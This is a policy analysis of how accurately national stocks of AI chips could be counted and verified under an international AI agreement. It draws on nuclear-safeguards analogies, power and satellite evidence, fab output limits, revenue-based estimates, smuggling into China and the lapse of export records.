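A reactor's graphite shows how much plutonium the reactor made, even if the state has since buried the plutonium, sold it or put it in warheads. Inspectors can therefore use graphite to test whether a declaration is complete, at least for the reactors they know about. AI chips have no equivalent. Finding a chip in a server rack proves only that the chip exists, and the rack holds no trace of other chips that the owner bought and put elsewhere.

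Graphite measurements give an estimate with a margin of error above and below it, but finding 1,000 chips shows only that the owner has at least 1,000. A baseline also needs an upper limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking what owners do with the chips they declare from making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Most of the physical evidence on AI chips helps with checking declared chips.

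### The chips themselves

AI chips can carry unique identifiers, and some also hold a secret cryptographic key, including Nvidia's H100, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If a chip can use its key to sign a message, inspectors can confirm that it is genuine and that the owner has not shown them the same chip at two sites. This fails if somebody extracts the key, and existing chips probably could not withstand attacks by a determined state, according to the same report. Identity checks also do not stop an owner from hiding chips to lower the count.

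Identifiers can test completeness only if there is a list to compare them with. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes creating one by tracking each chip to its final owner, but the list would miss chips sold before tracking began. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total number of chips from a sample of serial numbers, depending on how the manufacturer assigned them.

The evidence lasts only as long as the chip. An owner who bought more chips than it can show could claim to have scrapped the rest, much as a government could exaggerate its plutonium losses. Inspectors can measure plutonium in waste, but they could not tell how many processors went into a heap of recycled metal. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify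 their destruction. Both ideas work only for chips that owners scrap after the rules begin.

Chips also wear out with use. Current gradually displaces atoms in the wiring, and the transistors switch slightly more slowly as they age. Engineers already look for these signs when they suspect that used chips are being sold as new. Wear is a chip's closest equivalent to fluence, because it builds up over the chip's life and does not depend on records. It could help inspectors test a claim that a batch had spent two years in storage. Converting wear into hours of use would be difficult, however, because temperature and voltage affect the rate of ageing. Wear in one chip also does not show how many others exist.

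Finding hidden chips is harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that, from a distance, they look like any other computers and have no notable physical attributes. Inspectors would therefore have to look for what the chips need to run, mainly electricity and cooling.

### Power and heat

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Running one takes more power than that, because the server's other components and the building's cooling also use electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1,200 watts each. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is expected to need 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, not all of them H100s, or 1,500 watts per chip. The table uses both per-chip figures.

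| Chips | Chips alone, at 700 watts | With overhead, at 1,200 to 1,500 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 120 to 150 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 12 to 15 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 1.2 to 1.5 megawatts |
| 100 | 0.07 megawatts | 0.12 to 0.15 megawatts |

At the lower overhead, 100,000 chips use about as much electricity as 110,000 American homes, and 1,000 chips as much as 1,100 homes.

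A site's electricity supply limits how many chips can run there at full power at once. The electricity it used indicates the minimum number, provided that AI chips used nearly all of it. For example, a site with a 100-megawatt supply could run at most 83,000 H100s at once, at 1,200 watts each. If it used 500 gigawatt-hours in a year, it averaged 57 megawatts, which would take at least 48,000 H100s running without a break. The number in operation was probably between the two. Neither figure covers chips that were switched off or still in their boxes, so even perfect electricity data would not establish the maximum number the owner had.

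The calculation also depends on the chip model. A reactor's plutonium output per megawatt-day changes only slowly as the fuel burns, but computing per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to the same report. A 100-megawatt site filled with new chips in 2027 would hold about four times as many H100-equivalents as the same site filled in 2024. An analyst who assumed the chips were a year newer than they really were would get an estimate 60 percent too high.

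Data centres give off waste heat that is hard to hide, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed ones. But the heat stops soon after the machines do, so a late count would depend on thermal images taken while they were running. Detailed commercial thermal images have only recently become available. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, which can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, in March 2026.

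Electricity records may last longer, if the utility keeps them, but they don't include power the owner generates on site. An aerial photograph from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also notes that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more, so a government could power a secret cluster without the public grid.

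### What old satellite images can show

Archived images are probably the best late evidence about data centres, because satellite companies hold them and a data centre's owner cannot alter them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can use ordinary daylight images to recognise large halls with flat, pale roofs, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with wide circular fans. Older images are easier to obtain than new ones, and some show features now hidden from above, such as the foundations of a hall before the roof went on. An analyst may be able to estimate the number of rows of racks from these foundations.

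Dated images can expose a false claim about construction. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame seems to have neared completion only in August. The federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". An analyst could make the same comparison ten years later.

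Estimating the number of chips from such images is much less precise. Analysts at Epoch AI count the cooling units outside a building and use typical performance figures to estimate its total power. For Colossus this gives 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the expected 300. At 1,200 watts per chip, that is about 170,000 to 420,000 H100s. The upper estimate is two and a half times the lower one, even for a well-documented site whose location and purpose are publicly known. The federation notes that images cannot show the chips or how fast the fans were turning. They also cannot show whether the owner filled the hall or later replaced its chips with a newer generation.

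Undeclared sites are also hard to find in images. The federation confined its study to data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that even those may look too generic to identify unless analysts already know where they are. Smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

Scher and colleagues give the most explicit answer in their treaty proposal, which lists eleven methods for locating chips and rates each one for clusters of different sizes. The table shows their ratings for the harder task of checking another country's account. A dash means they do not rely on the method at that size.

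| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Supply chain tracking | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblower programmes | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
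| Black market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial surveillance | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Payment for handing over or storing chips | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | – | Somewhat |
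| Sting operations | – | – | – | – |

A government searching its own territory would find different methods useful. Scher and colleagues rate sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers, as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 100 chips, but too intrusive on another country's sovereignty to use abroad. Power monitoring is less useful at home, where officials have better sources of information.

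Both methods of detecting a site from outside become less useful as a cluster shrinks from 10,000 chips to 1,000 and its power demand falls from about 12 megawatts to just over 1. Small clusters still matter because the proposal would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. By the proposal's estimate, 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in under 12 days, and 100 could reach it in 117. The proposed registration deadlines are day 10 for the larger cluster and day 100 for the smaller, shortly before each could reach the limit if it started training on the first day.

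These ratings are judgements, not test results, and those for 10,000 chips look generous. The federation's minimum of 50 megawatts corresponds to roughly 33,000 to 42,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher co-wrote a year earlier, suggested that searching for data centres might work above 50,000 chips and that 5,000 would be too few to detect reliably. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. A reading of 12 megawatts would therefore give inspectors a site to visit, but they could not use it to work out how many chips were there.

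The difference is probably that Scher and colleagues assume inspectors can enter suspicious buildings. With that access, a few hundred candidate sites would be manageable. They suggest checking every aluminium smelter, in case a state has secretly converted one into a data centre. They also think it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried power lines, because satellite images would have shown the digging.

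A state that expected such a search would avoid large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a training run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and suggests that even a 30 percent increase in cost would not deter a government. An owner who wanted only to hide 100,000 chips from the baseline, not run them, could spread them over even more sites. Scher and colleagues expect to register most chips quickly because a few large facilities hold most of them. They base this projection on a statistical curve fitted to the sizes of known AI clusters. The owners of those clusters had no reason to hide them, so the curve cannot show how many chips a government might have kept out of the baseline.

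The methods that remain very useful for small clusters rely mainly on documents, informants and physical access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues similarly rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to find hidden chips, and list satellite images among the less robust supplements.

### Factory output as an upper limit

Inspectors could set an upper limit on the number of chips without finding every one, by establishing how many the factories had made, much as they would use the total from a reactor core. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips. It concludes that tracking critical equipment, such as the lithography machines that print the smallest features, could probably prevent secret production for years. A secret chip factory, or fab, is therefore much less likely than a secret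 data centre.

Each stage of production gives a limit of its own. A fab prints the processors, called dies while they are bare silicon, on discs called wafers. The main die of an H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres. A common approximation for the number that fit on a wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and S is the area of the die. The first term divides one area by the other, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the round edge. The result is about 63. If a fab had started 50,000 wafers of this design, it could have made no more than 3.15 million dies. Some dies never work, and if between 60 and 80 percent did, the number of usable ones would be between 1.9 and 2.5 million.

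An H100 also needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Other companies make these. Ten million stacks would be enough for at most two million H100s. In the last step, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the die and the memory on a shared base, and every finished chip goes through this once. The upper limit is therefore the lowest of three numbers:

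finished chips ≤ the smallest of (usable dies, memory stacks ÷ 5, packages completed)

A company that understated its wafer count would also need its memory suppliers and packaging plant to understate their own figures. These records can be checked against each other, like the paired records at West Valley.

Arms inspectors have monitored factory output before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Baker's plan for monitoring fabs would work the same way, and would also check their purchases of materials against declared output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes on-site inspections to confirm that a fab stays within a permitted number of chips. But inspectors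 at the gate can count only the chips that leave after inspections start.

### What would remain in a fab years later?

To reconstruct past chip output, inspectors would need the log of wafers started for each design, the share of dies that worked, memory deliveries, the packaging plant's totals and the shipping papers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare a chip registry with similar sources, including fab output logs, customs documents and purchase data from large cloud companies. The registry would be kept continuously, but inspectors could make the same comparison afterwards if the documents survived.

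All of these are records. The physical evidence is much weaker, because nothing permanent in a fab seems to change in proportion to the number of AI chips it has made. The machines wear as they process wafers, but technicians replace the worn parts, and the wear does not depend much on whether the wafers held AI processors or phone chips. Surviving photomasks, the patterned plates used to print a chip design, would show which chips a fab could make but not how many it made. Rejected dies might give some idea of the failure rate, if nobody had recycled them.

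Multiplying the number of lithography machines in a fab by their top speed and years in service gives the most wafers the fab could have processed. This limit would be very loose if the same lines also made phone and laptop processors. A fab also leaves no residue comparable to the tails from an enrichment plant. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down, which is much easier than working out how many AI chips it made while open.

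Inspectors counting AI chips would not need to look as far back as nuclear inspectors. AI chips last only a few years in service, so a count in 2035 could probably ignore most chips made before the late 2020s. Scher and colleagues ask manufacturers and distributors for sales records covering only the previous few years. Inspectors at Yongbyon would have to account for fuel from 1989.

### From a world total to one country's stock

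Even a perfect count of chips produced would set an upper limit only on the world's stock. A reactor's plutonium belongs to the state that runs it, unless that state transfers it, but a fab in Taiwan supplies buyers in many countries. To estimate one country's share, analysts would have to subtract what everyone else holds. This subtraction magnifies errors, as it did when South Africa calculated its enriched uranium from feed and tails.

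Suppose factories had made 10 million H100-equivalents that were still in use, and all countries but one held 8 million of them. The last country would have 2 million. If the first two figures each had an independent error of 5 percent, the errors would be 500,000 and 400,000, which combine to about 640,000, or 32 percent of the last country's stock. That country could not have more than 10 million, but that limit would be of little use in negotiating a baseline.

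Smuggling makes the subtraction harder, because records of a chip's first buyer do not show where it went next. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Factory totals presumably include these chips, so a more accurate production count would not narrow that range.

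The comparison with a reactor works better for a country that designs and makes its own chips. Everything its fabs produce stays in the national stock unless it is exported, so their output would set an upper limit on the domestically made part of that stock. But the country would also hold the wafer logs and decide whether inspectors could enter the fabs. If a reactor's logbook is untrustworthy, inspectors can partly make up for it by measuring the graphite, but a fab contains nothing they could use in the same way.

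## How accurately can national AI chip stocks be estimated today?

Chips and fabs hold little physical evidence of past production, so analysts estimate AI chip stocks mainly from company accounts. These accounts are recent, the chip makers are still in business and report revenue every quarter, and journalists and financial analysts follow the market closely. The errors in today's estimates are therefore a benchmark for judging any count made years later.

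### From revenue to chips

The top-down method starts with what chip makers earn and works towards what each buyer holds. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe how Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, the largest seller:

chips sold = computing revenue × share earned by that model ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its computing revenue each quarter and says roughly how that revenue divides between chip models. It seldom discloses prices, so estimates of its sales use prices from press reports and analysts. One estimate for February and March 2022 is that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s, the model before the H100, at about $12,000 each. An A100 does about 0.315 times the work of an H100, so these chips count as 46,554 H100-equivalents.

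Those digits look more precise than they are. The team runs the calculation many times with different plausible prices and shares (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the range that contains 90 percent of the results. For this batch, the range is 113,423 to 191,482 chips, or 23 percent below to 30 percent above the central estimate.

Nvidia has provided one good check on the model's estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, the model underestimates total computing capacity by about 7 percent.

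The model agrees with Huang's Hopper figure partly because the team adjusted it, so this was not a blind test like the one at Trawsfynydd. When the team corrected a programming error in January 2026, the model estimated more Hopper chips than Huang had disclosed, and they raised their price assumptions until the total was almost back where it had been.

Google does not publish how many TPUs, its in-house AI chips, it owns. You et al. start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimate that Google paid it about $12 billion for TPUs in 2025. They divide this by an estimated price per chip, based on the cost of the parts and a guess at Broadcom's profit margin. For the most advanced TPU of 2025, their price is about $12,000, while one research firm had estimated $8,000. In January 2026 they revised their assumptions about Broadcom's profit margin and how quickly production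 had moved from one TPU model to the next. Their count of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their estimate of total computing capacity rose by 36 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) now puts that capacity at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The January revision moved the estimate by about twice the margin of error that this range implies.

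There is no revenue figure for Amazon's Trainium chips, so You and colleagues used satellite images and company statements to count about 1.3 million at two campuses. They judged that these were roughly half of the total and estimated 2.5 million overall. They also had a Morgan Stanley forecast, based on packaging capacity, that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million of its main model in 2025. They now think about 2 million shipped that year. Packaging capacity can constrain an estimate of chip numbers only if the analyst knows how much of it each customer used.

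### From sales to a stock

Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at "more than 15 million". The increase probably combines a further quarter of sales with revisions like the one for TPUs. If installation takes about three months, about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, a fifth fewer than had been sold. If a treaty did not specify whether uninstalled chips count, the resulting discrepancy would be larger than the error in the Nvidia model.

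You and colleagues do not subtract failed or scrapped chips, although they expect a chip to last only three to six years. This omission matters little for now because most chips are new. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips older than T years make up 2.5^−T of all capacity ever sold, which is 6 percent at three years and 0.4 percent at six. If sales stopped growing, ignoring retirements would soon become one of the largest sources of error in the estimate.

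The remaining step is to divide the chips among their owners. Nvidia says that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks whether each company's capital spending could have paid for its share. It estimates that the five largest American buyers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

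This method works much better for companies than for countries. About a quarter of Nvidia's capacity belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot break down, including many smaller cloud companies and buyers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain, whose governments back national AI projects. The method gives no total for those countries. It also tracks chips by owner rather than by location. In October 2026 Epoch AI released estimates by location, derived from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting chips that China makes itself. The American figure nearly matches the 71 percent for the five companies, but those companies also run data centres abroad, and other owners have chips in the United States.

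### Why lists of data centres fall short

The bottom-up method is to list known computing clusters and add up their chips. Epoch AI estimated that its cluster database covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in early 2025, and coverage was uneven. The database included between 20 and 37 percent of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, and 43 percent of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's. It covered about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market.

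This is probably because such a list depends on what owners announce and what outsiders happen to find. Meta has talked openly about the size of its fleet, but few companies have a reason to publicise a cluster that only their own staff use. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the data to compare countries, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason. Even a complete list would not show who benefits from the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the database, notes that customers can use many of the listed systems remotely through cloud services.

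Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI now also tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI capacity. The older database lists over 500 clusters but covered much less of that capacity. A few dozen very large sites hold much of the world's capacity, and these are the ones analysts can see from above. Smaller sites make up much of the rest and will be harder to add.

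The 44 percent coverage figure cannot independently check the top-down total, because calculating coverage requires a total from another source. If the estimate of world sales were 10 percent too high, the same 86 sites would hold about 48 percent of the true total. The list of sites is more useful for testing estimates for individual owners. The data centre that Oracle was filling at Abilene, Texas, held about 250,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025, roughly half of what Epoch AI thinks Oracle bought in the first nine months of that year. That share is plausible for Oracle's biggest project, and the site's count would have ruled out an estimate of 200,000 for the whole company.

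### How many chips did smugglers bring into China?

China's stock is the hardest to estimate with these methods because some of its chips arrived in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI combined two separate estimates to reach a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate comes from adding up public allegations that chips were diverted from the legal market, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Journalists have also reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported, though nobody has shown that the missing chips went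 to China.

The analysts then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and divided it by their estimate of the share of smuggling that is detected. A simplified version of this calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases, for a total of about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 0.8 for the accuracy of the reports leaves about 153,000. If a quarter of smuggling is detected, the true amount is about 610,000, not far from the 530,000 in the full simulation. It falls to 190,000 if 80 percent is detected and rises to 1.5 million if only 10 percent is. The simulation's range for this side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection accounts for nearly all of its width.

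Nobody has measured that detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 percent after looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, where it puts the rates at 25 and 33 percent. It gives the upper end of the range as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

The other estimate multiplies the number of vendors inside China, where trading in these chips is legal, by the number of chips each sells. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25, and a *New York Times* reporter found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. The analysts assumed 38 to 150 vendors for 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

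The published range is the average of the two estimates. Its top is 5.5 times its bottom, compared with 9 and 10 times for the separate estimates. But the published range is probably too narrow, because the two estimates are not independent. Both rely on investigative journalism, and some cases appear in both.

Other estimates offer less support than they appear to, because they share much of the same evidence. Epoch AI's model for sellers in China follows *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS that put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, starts from the same figure and reaches 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk counts the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, whereas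 Epoch AI gets 103,000 because it allows for older A100s among them. A single news story can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

Smuggling hardly affects the world total but greatly affects China's. Epoch AI estimates China's legal supply at about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 710,000 from Huawei and 20,000 from AMD, or 1.13 million in total. Adding smuggled chips gives a median of 1.8 million and a range of 1.4 to 2.7 million, or 7 to 14 percent of the world's capacity. Even if the legal estimates are exactly right, the top of this range is nearly double the bottom.

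In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. The Supermicro case involved about 56,000 H100-equivalents per billion dollars, and at that ratio the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these are probably chips from the known cases, and trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how officials record goods in transit. Still, neither government compiled its figures to count chips, so this is one of the few checks that doesn't depend on journalists.

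### How many chips does Huawei make?

Domestic production is also hard to count, even though Huawei is a large company with known products. Its main AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the faster 910C. For 2024, You and colleagues found that most estimates of 910B output fell between 400,000 and 450,000, although the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. Estimates for 2025 vary more. The table lists those from the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, the US Commerce Department, and the market-research firm IDC, whose figure appeared in Tom's Hardware. The last column converts the estimates to H100 equivalents using You and colleagues' ratios, which count a 910B as about 0.35 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.77.

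| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000, depending on the model |
| Bernstein | 700,000, half of them 910Cs | about 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000, mostly 910Cs | about 550,000 |
| IDC | 812,000 | – |
| You and colleagues | 800,000, three-quarters of them 910Cs | 530,000 (450,000 to 620,000) |

The highest count is four times the lowest. You et al. suspect that the Commerce Department was counting only chips made entirely in China, while Huawei had also been using TSMC processor dies and imported memory. If so, part of the gap comes from different definitions. The narrow count is useful for estimating how many chips China can make without foreign help, but a baseline should include every chip Huawei has finished, wherever the parts came from.

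The rest of the disagreement is real. Bernstein's figure converts to about 390,000 H100-equivalents, which is below You and colleagues' range because You and colleagues trusted SemiAnalysis's more detailed work and set their range around it. Their range therefore reflects a judgement about which analyst is right and understates how far informed people disagree. Epoch AI also assumes in its ownership figures that Huawei sold everything it made, which it acknowledges may be wrong.

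ChinaTalk also counts nine Chinese producers smaller than Huawei, including Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. Together they contribute about 200,000 H100-equivalents that are missing from Epoch AI's sales data. Unit counts are especially hard to use when the products vary this much. IDC's 2025 figures for China include 160,000 AMD chips, but AMD reported only $390 million in sales of its China model, which is 32,500 chips at $12,000 each. IDC probably also counted other, cheaper cards.

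ChinaTalk's full account of China's computing supply, in H100-equivalents, is as follows.

| Source of supply | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips abroad, used over the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
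| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the chips abroad, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million, the same as the median from Epoch AI's figures. The match is partly luck, because ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 more domestic chips and about 200,000 fewer smuggled ones, which cancel out. The two estimates are not fully independent either, since ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei and for legal imports from Epoch AI. A colleague of ChinaTalk's author also reached about 2.8 million by working backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two worked separately and compared notes only at the end, so this agreement is better evidence, but medians with ranges this wide can match by chance. ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is right to within an order of magnitude.

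### What company books would settle

A government with legal access to company accounts could remove many of these errors. Nvidia and AMD know how many chips of each model they have shipped, and Broadcom knows how many TPUs it has delivered. Their records would replace the estimates of prices, profit margins and product mix that cause most of the uncertainty about legal sales. They would also show unsold inventory, which the ownership figures exclude. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025.

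CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, gives an idea of how much an owner's disclosures can help. Before going public, it reported having 250,000 graphics processors and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI combined this with later power figures to estimate that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation, with a range of 811,000 to 866,000. That range stays within 5 percent of the central estimate and is far narrower than the range for TPUs. It may be a little too narrow, because Epoch AI's estimate for installed chips alone is 781,000, with a range of 758,000 to 805,000, but its own cross-check from power capacity gives 734,000, which is below that range.

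Sellers' records are less reliable about who ends up with the chips. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that assemble servers, and states in its filings that its revenue from the final customers is an estimate. A government would also need the assemblers' records, and it would need the cloud companies' records to find out how much capacity Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. The records of Huawei's output are in China, where Beijing could read them, but a foreign negotiator would have only what China chose to declare.

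Accounts would also not settle how to compare different kinds of chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with export controls, has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200. The roughly 1.5 million H20s sold in China therefore count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running a finished model. China's stock would be considerably larger if chips were compared on that ability. Even the basic specifications of Huawei's chips are in doubt. Published speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. Engineers could resolve that by testing a few chips, but negotiators would still have to agree on a unit for comparing different chips.

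Sellers' accounts help less with smuggling than with any other source of error, because a diverted chip appears in them as an ordinary sale. Audits of buyers would help more. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a gap of about 37 percent. If governments checked every large buyer in South-East Asia this way, they could replace much of the guesswork about undetected smuggling with a count of missing chips, though they would still have to find out how many of those had reached China.

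## How much accuracy is lost when chip records lapse?

Company records could settle many of today's disagreements about chip numbers, but only while somebody still holds them. Record lapse is the loss of sales, shipping and ownership records through expiry, deletion, resale or the closure of firms. It is the main reason to expect a late chip count to be much less accurate than a present one. Nobody has measured this loss of accuracy, because nobody has yet tried to reconstruct an old chip stock. But figures have been published for some of the factors that determine it, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how large it could be and when it would occur.

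### How long must firms keep their records?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, requires exporters to keep their records for five years. Under its *Period of retention* rule, the five years run from the latest of several events, including the export itself and any later re-export or diversion that the exporter knows about. A separate rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, sets the same period for shipping documents. The US Census Bureau keeps its own copies of the electronic export filings.

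Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, also requires exporters and importers of controlled technology to keep records for five years, under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023). The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, requires exporters to keep records for at least five years from the end of the year of export.

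The retention period for the oldest relevant records is therefore about to end. From early 2027, exporters of the A100s that Nvidia sold in early 2022 may discard their records, unless they know of a later transfer. The same applies to the first H100s from the second half of that year.

These periods are minimums, and many firms keep records for longer. The Norwegian reactor's chart rolls likewise survived despite a label telling staff to discard them after five years. American exporters may not destroy a record that an agency has asked for, even if the request was informal or the five years have passed. A government that expected to need a baseline could therefore preserve many of the files at little cost by asking for them now.

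Accounting records often last longer than export records. American tax authorities tell owners to keep equipment records until some years after they dispose of the equipment. Chinese accounting rules in force since 2016 require companies to keep ledgers and vouchers for 30 years, and the record card for each fixed asset until five years after the company scraps it. Chips are fixed assets, so their owner's books should usually last at least as long as the chips. But inspectors want to check the owner's declaration, and the independent copies held by exporters and shippers may disappear after five years.

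### What happens to the evidence about one batch?

Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 H100s to a server maker in June 2024. The server maker builds them into 125 servers with eight chips each and sells these to a cloud company in another country. At this point Nvidia, the server maker, the cloud company and the customs authorities could all help confirm that the batch exists.

Some of this evidence is already vague. The server maker's invoice may list servers but not the chips inside them. Public trade statistics are vaguer still because their product codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a site that presents such statistics. An archived trade table might show an unusual rise in the value of imports, but it would not show that they included 1,000 H100s.

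The cloud company then rents the servers out. Most developers of frontier AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If the rental contracts disappear, inspectors can still count the chips in the cloud company's data centers, but they cannot tell who was using them. The missing information matters only if an agreement attributes rented capacity to the customer. Long contracts make past users a little easier to identify. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so the chips it uses stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

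In 2027 the cloud company sells half the servers to a reseller abroad. If the American exporter learns of the sale, its five-year record-keeping period restarts and runs until 2032. Otherwise, it may discard its file in June 2029. The rule therefore requires exporters to keep records longer for transfers they know about than for transfers kept secret from them.

The reseller splits the servers into small lots and later goes out of business, leaving nobody to answer an inspector's questions. Small lots are common in this trade. The alleged smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected range from six chips to about 80,000. Even investigators with legal powers struggle to follow chips through intermediaries. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the $2.5 billion of servers to China.

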